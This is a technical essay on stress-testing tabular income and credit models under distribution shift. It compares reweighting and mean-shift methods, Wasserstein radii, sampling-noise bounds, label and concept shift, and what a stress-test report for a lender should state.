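On Adult Income, the two studies' curves mostly move in the same direction. Bachoc and colleagues tested logistic regression, XGBoost and a random forest on about 6,400 rows, using the same stress scale. More education and larger capital gains again led to more predictions of high income, and the age curve flattened at a stress level of about 0.25. They say this level corresponds to an age of 34, but it must be higher, since the average age in the dataset is about 39 and a positive stress level raises the mean. The curves may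 have similar shapes for different reasons. Reweighting gives more weight to real older people, many of whom have cut their hours or retired, while the shift turns full-time workers of 50 into full-time workers of 70.

Reweighting also gave error rates, because the rows keep their outcomes. Errors rose most when the researchers increased average working hours, followed by education. They explain the first result by noting that most high earners work long hours, but many people who work long hours don't earn much. If so, the task gets harder, and the model may be no worse than before. A better model therefore could not always avoid a rise in error under reweighting.

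The methods also differ in how many new predictions they need. Reweighting needs none, because it uses predictions the tester already has. Bachoc and colleagues used it to compute 21 stress levels for each of 10 features on 10,000 rows in 0.76 seconds. A mean shift needs new predictions at every level except zero. With 21 levels and 9,769 rows, that comes to about 195,000 queries per feature, and a full grid of 21 by 21 levels for two features takes more than four million. A lender that pays its vendor per query may have to use fewer levels or a sample of the rows.

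### Other explanations of the same model

Monteiro and Loubes also compared their curves with two common explanation methods for an XGBoost model of the Adult data: SHAP and a count of how often each feature appears in the model's trees. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. Capital gain had the largest share for one person they picked, but marital status came first when they averaged SHAP values over the dataset. Age appeared in the trees most often. They conclude that their approach gives a "more reasonable" explanation for a whole population.

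The experiment can't support that conclusion. They had no independent knowledge of which features matter most, so they could not check whether the rankings were right. They also match the SHAP result for capital gain, which comes from XGBoost, to their curve for naive Bayes. Agreement between one person's explanation in one model and a population curve for another is weak evidence for either method. Their curves cover only numeric features, so marital status could not have come first however the model uses it.

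The results don't even conflict, because each method answers a different question.

| Method | Question it answers | Top feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, one person | What moved this prediction away from the average? | Capital gain |
| SHAP, averaged | What moves predictions most across the people in the data? | Marital status |
| Tree count | Which feature do the trees split on most often? | Age |
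| Mean shift (naive Bayes) | Which change in a mean alters the share of high incomes most? | Capital gain |

Capital gain can be decisive for the few people who have one and still rank low on average, since most people have none. A mean shift gives everybody a gain, so the feature then matters for all of them. Age probably gets a high tree count partly because its dozens of values give trees many places to split, while a yes-or-no column gives them only one. In their stability test, Monteiro and Loubes also call age highly relevant, so their assessment of age is fairly close to its ranking by tree count.

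A fairer comparison would include marital status. Scholbeck and colleagues describe a suitable test for categories, in which the tester chooses one category, such as "married", switches every row in another category to it, and records the change in each prediction. A tester can also simulate data so that the true effects are known. Bachoc and colleagues generated a million rows from a logistic regression with five independent features and known coefficients, and their curves recovered the signs and the order of the coefficients. This check is useful but easy, because reweighting one independent feature leaves the others unchanged, so it doesn't test how the method handles correlated features.

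### A fairness ratio that moves with the population

Disparate impact is the rate of positive predictions in one group divided by the rate in another. Monteiro and Loubes divide the rate for women by the rate for men, so a value of 1 means that the model predicts high incomes equally often for both. The tester can compute this ratio for moved rows because it requires only the predictions and the gender column. Fairness measures that compare error rates also require true outcomes, which the moved rows lack.

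Raising the mean capital gain moved the ratio closer to 1. The model did not change, and the shift did not depend on gender, so men and women received the same extra gain.

Simple arithmetic may explain much of the change. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 10% of women and 25% of men, a ratio of 0.4. If the shift adds 15 percentage points to both rates, they become 25% and 40%, and the ratio rises to 0.63 although the gap is still 15 points. The ratio of low-income predictions moves further from 1, from 1.2 (90/75) to 1.25 (75/60). A fairness figure therefore depends on both the model and the population used to measure it, and should be reported with a description of that population.

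### When a changed prediction is a mistake

All these curves measure sensitivity, and a sensitive model isn't necessarily weak. If people with more education tend to earn more, a good income model has to predict more high incomes for a more educated population, so the changes to nearly 10% of the labels might all be correct. In Il Idrissi and colleagues' flood example, a formula supplied the right answers, and the neural network failed because its highest predictions hardly moved when the true water levels rose steeply.

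Monteiro and Loubes acknowledge that they don't yet have quantitative criteria for describing the curves. They suggest measuring whether a curve only rises or only falls, how much it varies in total and how sharply it bends. These measures would help to compare features, but they wouldn't separate good responses from bad ones, because a smooth, steadily rising curve may still rise too slowly.

For shifts within the range of the data, the tester can partly check the model's response by reweighting the rows to raise mean education. She then compares the share of people who actually earned more than \$50,000 with the share the model predicts. If the actual share rises by 8 points and the predicted share by 3, the model responds too little. For larger shifts, she can write down the direction and rough size of the response she expects before running the model, which at least keeps her from accepting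 any curve as reasonable after seeing it.

These curves don't forecast the effects of a policy. A model can predict higher incomes for educated people because education goes along with family wealth, and giving everyone another year of school wouldn't change their families' wealth.

### Models with standardized inputs

Monteiro and Loubes used only tree-based and generative models on tabular data, to avoid standardized inputs. But standardization removes a shift only if the system recomputes the scaling on the shifted rows. If it keeps the scaling from training, a shift of $h$ becomes $h/\sigma$ in the model's input, where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues similarly note that the right step size depends on the feature's scale at training time. For a model trained on weights in grams, adding a kilogram means adding 1,000.

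A lender that can't see inside the vendor's system can check whether the scaling changes with the batch by submitting one shifted row on its own and then again as part of the whole shifted table. If the two outputs for that row differ, the system is probably using batch statistics. Even batch normalization, a layer in some neural networks that rescales values using the current batch during training, normally uses stored averages afterward.

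Some scaling steps hide part of a shift even when they stay fixed. For example, a system may map ages 18 to 90 onto the range 0 to 1 and set anything outside that range to the nearest endpoint. Everyone the shift moves past 90 then has the same scaled age as a 90-year-old, so the curve flattens regardless of what the model learned.

The restriction left out logistic regression and neural networks, which would have been useful to compare with trees. A tree model's predictions stop changing once every row has passed the last split, but a logistic regression's log-odds keep changing at the same rate however far the rows move. Plotting both kinds of model together would let a reader see how much of the curve at high stress levels comes from the data and how much from the way each model extrapolates.

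## Choosing the radius and checking against real shifts

A stress curve shows how a model responds at every level of shift, but a lender still has to decide which levels matter. The lender can't decide this from the radius alone, because the radius depends on the ground cost and the units of the columns. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, trained models for 15 prediction tasks on one group of rows and tested them on another, such as rows from a different region or level of risk. They also measured how far apart the two groups were, using a transport distance related to the Wasserstein distance.

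| Task | Transport distance | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in children's blood | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Repayment of home equity loans | 19.4 | 22.6 |
| Unemployment | 75.5 | 1.3 |
| Death in intensive care | 64,479,092,736 | 6.3 |

The huge value for the intensive care shift probably comes from columns that contain very large numbers. That shift wasn't 50 billion times as severe as the one in children's blood tests.

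Two models' results are comparable if the tester used the same rows, ground cost and search effort for both. If she gives one model 2,000 queries per row and the other 50, the second may look safer only because the search found fewer of its errors. The ranking can also depend on the radius, as it depended on the error threshold for the two five-row models compared earlier. Plotting the whole curve and marking the radii that seem realistic is therefore better than reporting the result at a single radius.

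### Radii from past data

To find a realistic radius, the lender can measure past shifts. With five years of applications, it can compute the Wasserstein distance between each year and the next and mark the largest of the four. If it plans to expand, it can use the distance between two regions it already serves. It has to compute these distances with the same columns, scaling and ground cost as in the test. Four distances aren't many, and a recession may cause a larger shift than any of them, so the lender might also mark twice the largest.

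If the lender scores the same customers every year, it can pair each customer's record with their record a year later. The root mean square of the changes is an upper bound on the W2 distance between the two years' data, but the true distance may be much smaller. For example, if two customers swap incomes, their changes raise the bound even though the distribution of incomes stays the same.

Part of any measured distance is sampling noise, since two samples from one population never match exactly. To estimate this noise floor, the tester pools the rows from two years, splits them at random into two parts the same sizes as the original years, and measures the distance between the parts. She repeats this a hundred times. If the distance between the real years is larger than 95 of the 100 random distances, noise alone is an unlikely explanation.

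### Why many features swamp the distance

With one numeric feature, the noise in W1 normally shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of rows $n$ grows. With $d$ continuous features, where $d$ is at least 3, the usual rate is much slower:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(P_n,P)\big]\approx C\,n^{-1/d}.$$

Here $P$ is the population, $P_n$ is a sample of $n$ rows from it, and $C$ depends on the population.

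| Numeric features | Rows needed to halve the noise | Noise left with 100 times as many rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | 10% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 63% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 times as many | 79% |

The rate is slow because a sample can't fill a space with many dimensions. A ball of radius $r$ around a sampled row has volume proportional to $r^d$, so for $n$ such balls to cover half of the population, $r$ can fall only as fast as $n^{-1/d}$. The rest of the population is more than $r$ away from every sampled row.

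By this argument, if a dataset has 20 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the W1 distance between two random samples of 5,000 rows averages at least 1.87, even though both come from the same population. If one feature is age, with a standard deviation of 15 years before scaling, a lender that used this sampling noise as its radius would include populations 28 years older on average in its stress test.

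Subtracting the noise floor from the measured distance can underestimate the real shift. If the noise in W2 is 1.9 and the mean of one feature rises by 1, the measured distance is about $\sqrt{1.9^2+1^2}=2.15$. Subtracting 1.9 leaves 0.25, a quarter of the real shift.

It's safer to measure each feature separately and combine the results. With Euclidean distance between rows,

$$W_2(P,Q)^2\;\ge\;\sum_{j}W_2(P_j,Q_j)^2,$$

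where $P_j$ and $Q_j$ are the distributions of feature $j$ alone. Suppose that between two years, debt ratios moved by 0.12 standard deviations, incomes by 0.05 and ages by 0.04, and nothing else changed. The combined distance is then at least 0.14. This figure misses changes in how the features go together, such as debt rising among the young and falling among the old. Strongly correlated features also add less noise than the table suggests, because the rows then occupy fewer dimensions.

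### Sampling error at a fixed radius

Once the tester has fixed the radius, the number of features matters much less. The worst error rate depends on the test set only through the distance from each row to its nearest error, which is a single number per row. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the share of such numbers below any cutoff can differ between a sample and its population. In the duality formula for error rates, each row's term falls steadily as its distance grows, so the average term can't be further off than those shares are. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

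$$\sup_{\varepsilon}\big|V_n(\varepsilon)-V(\varepsilon)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $V_n(\varepsilon)$ is the worst error rate in the ball around the test set and $V(\varepsilon)$ is the one in the ball around the population. With 5,000 independent rows, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.9 percentage points, for all radii at once and any number of features. It holds for tree models too. With 400 rows, the margin is 6.8 points. If the search misses some of the nearest errors, the margin applies to the rate that the same search would find in the whole population, which may be lower than the true worst rate.

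For smoother losses, Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove a related inequality. They study the training of robust models, but their result also covers a fixed model, as the case in which the set of candidate models has one member. If the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$, the chance that the worst loss around the test set is too low by at least $2D_n+t$ is at most

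$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{\beta^2}\Big),$$

and the same holds for its being too high. The term $D_n$ measures the complexity of the problem and, under suitable assumptions, shrinks to zero as the sample grows. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 5,000 rows, $t$ is 0.017 at 95% confidence in one direction. The loss must have a finite Lipschitz constant in the features. The squared error of a logistic regression's predicted probability qualifies, but error counts and tree models don't. Birrell and Shen prove a similar result for neighbourhoods that combine moving rows with reweighting them, for classification only.

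They also distinguish guarantees for a fixed radius from guarantees in which the radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows. A shrinking radius suits training, where it protects against overfitting, but a stress tester needs a fixed one because a larger test set doesn't reduce how much the lender's applicants will change next year.

### When the outcomes change but the features don't

Suppose the economy worsens and applicants at every level of income and debt default twice as often. The features look the same, so the model makes the same predictions. Among 800 approved applicants, the lender now faces 80 defaults instead of 40. A stress test that shifts only the features would not have revealed this risk.

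When the share of defaulters rises from 5% to 10%, some probability mass has to change from "repaid" to "defaulted". If changing an outcome has an infinite transport cost, a Wasserstein ball excludes the new population at every radius. This happens in the tests by Blanchet and colleagues when rows can move but can't be reweighted. Reweighting can raise the share by doubling the weight on defaulters, but it can't add defaults among types of applicants who have never defaulted in the data.

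The tester could instead assign a finite distance $\kappa$ to changing an outcome. But every correct prediction is then at most $\kappa$ away from becoming an error, whatever the model. With a distance of 2 and a W1 radius of 0.2, the worst error rate rises by at least 10 points for every model whose error rate starts at 90% or lower, so the test reveals less about how the models differ. A specific scenario is more useful. For example, the lender could double the default rate in one industry and recalculate its expected losses from the predictions it already has.

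### How often the relation changes in real tables

The relation between features and outcome seems to change often in tabular data, because tables leave out much of what determines an outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models in one place or period and tested them in another. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changed features and a part due to the changed relation. To isolate the relation, they reweighted the rows towards feature values common in both populations and compared the outcomes there.

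They report 169 pairs of populations with a loss of more than 8 points. The changed relation explained more than half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, although they write in the introduction that it was the main cause in 80%. The table shows seven pairs that they examined closely. Its last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the original population predicted its accuracy in the new one, across 22 training methods with 200 settings each, where 1 is a perfect linear fit.

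| Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey times, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
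| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by sampling Californians of different ages. The others are natural.

Whether the relation between the features and the label changes depends partly on which columns the table has. Liu and colleagues suspected that language explained some of the loss in Puerto Rico, so they added a column for English proficiency, and the loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Part of the apparent change in the relation was a change in a missing feature, which a stress test can't shift. Adding the same column brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

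In New York, most of the loss between 2010 and 2017 came from changes in the features. A lender concerned with next year's applicants in a familiar market may face a shift more like that one than like the move from California to Puerto Rico. One example from insurance data is weak evidence for this, though, and in a recession the relation between features and outcomes could change within a year.

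Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the accuracy lost and either their transport distance or their measure of changed relations. The loss did rise with the change in the share of positive outcomes (correlation 0.71). Accuracy fell by 11 to 34 points on the four tasks where that share changed most, and by at most 6.3 points on the other eleven. A test that moves rows but keeps their outcomes holds this share fixed, so it omits the change most closely linked to the largest losses.

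They tentatively suggest that changed features, rather than changed relations, explain most of the remaining loss. That would be hard to reconcile with the findings of Liu and colleagues, but the evidence is weak because it rests on a correlation of 0.99 between the two distance measures across the 15 tasks. Two intensive care tasks have values in the tens of billions on both measures, and they produce that correlation almost regardless of the other 13.

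Neither study can show how often deployed models fail, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a significant loss, and the 169 pairs include only those with large losses.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025) expanded the earlier study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and changes in the relation were still the most common type of shift. No choice of radius can supply information that the original data lack, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that these data may offer little insight into the new population when the relation changes.

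### Whether stress results predict real losses

A stress test helps a lender choose between models if the ones that do badly in it also lose the most accuracy when the population changes. It wouldn't have helped with the home equity loans in TableShift, for example, where eight of the twelve training methods had identical results. Their accuracy was 74.5% on the original type of borrower and 43.1% on the new one. These models almost certainly predicted the same outcome for everybody, since the 31.4-point fall matches the change in the share of positive outcomes.

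Moving features can't change the predictions of such a model. Its worst error rate stays at 25.5% at every radius, so it would look perfectly stable in a worst-case search. CatBoost scored slightly lower on the original borrowers, at 72.7%, but 58.2% on the new ones. Its predictions apparently depended on the features, so a large enough radius would have made it look like the worse choice.

Ordinary test accuracy is an alternative to stress tests for predicting how models will perform on shifted data. Across all tasks and models in TableShift, accuracy on the original population had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on the new one. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found the same relationship in nine recent foundation models. In the seven pairs from Liu and colleagues, ordinary accuracy predicted best where the features had changed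 but their relation to the label had not. Feature-shift stress tests are designed for those cases, so they can add little to what ordinary accuracy already predicts. Where ordinary accuracy predicts badly, the relation has usually changed, and a feature shift doesn't represent that.

Results from robust training also give some reason to doubt that a low worst-case loss within a ball protects models against real shifts. If it did, training to reduce that loss should help, but Wang and colleagues found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model class and its settings mattered more than the choice of ball or its radius. This evidence is indirect, because robust training changes the model in other ways, and the robust methods in the 2023 study mainly reweighted rows instead of moving them.

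A direct check would be fairly easy, because Blanchet and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used census income data from California. A researcher could train 20 different models on that data and hold them fixed. She would use only Californian rows to record each model's ordinary accuracy, its worst error rate at several radii, and the smallest shift that raises its error rate by 10 points. She would then measure how much accuracy each model loses in the other states and Puerto Rico.

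For each new population, the researcher computes the rank correlation between the models' stress scores and their real losses. With 20 models, the correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. A harder test is whether the stress scores predict the losses better than ordinary accuracy alone does. The researcher should also separate populations where the features changed from those where the relation between features and outcome changed, because a stress test that shifts only the features has a reasonable chance of predicting losses only in the first group. Liu and colleagues found that model rankings varied a lot between targets, even for the same task and original population, so one set of stress scores can't be right for every target.

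A lender that already has some outcomes from the new market should use them. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, choosing each method's settings on Puerto Rican data substantially improved robust methods and tree ensembles. Adding 250 rows from the group for which the relation had changed most helped more than adding 250 random rows from Puerto Rico.

### What a report should state

A reader can't interpret a worst error rate without knowing how the tester produced it. The right-hand column shows what a lender might write.

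| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference sample | 5,000 applications from 2025 with equal weights, none of them used in training |
| Ground cost and distance | W2; numeric columns divided by their standard deviation in 2025; a changed category counts as 0.5 |
| Radius or target | All radii from 0 to 0.5, with the largest yearly shift since 2020 marked at 0.14 |
| Constraints | Ages from 18 to 90 in whole years; debt ratio recalculated from income and payments; no final row breaks a rule |
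| Search budget | 2,000 queries per row, with the same search for every model; the worst error rate found is a lower bound |
| Uncertainty | 1.9 points either way for sampling, at 95% confidence |
| Outcomes | Each applicant keeps the observed outcome, so the default rate stays at 6% |

A projection uses a target instead of a radius, and the report gives the resulting distance. For a breaking shift, the report gives the loss threshold and the reason for choosing it. The lender should write down the radius or threshold before running the models, because someone who has seen the curves can pick a point where their preferred model looks best.
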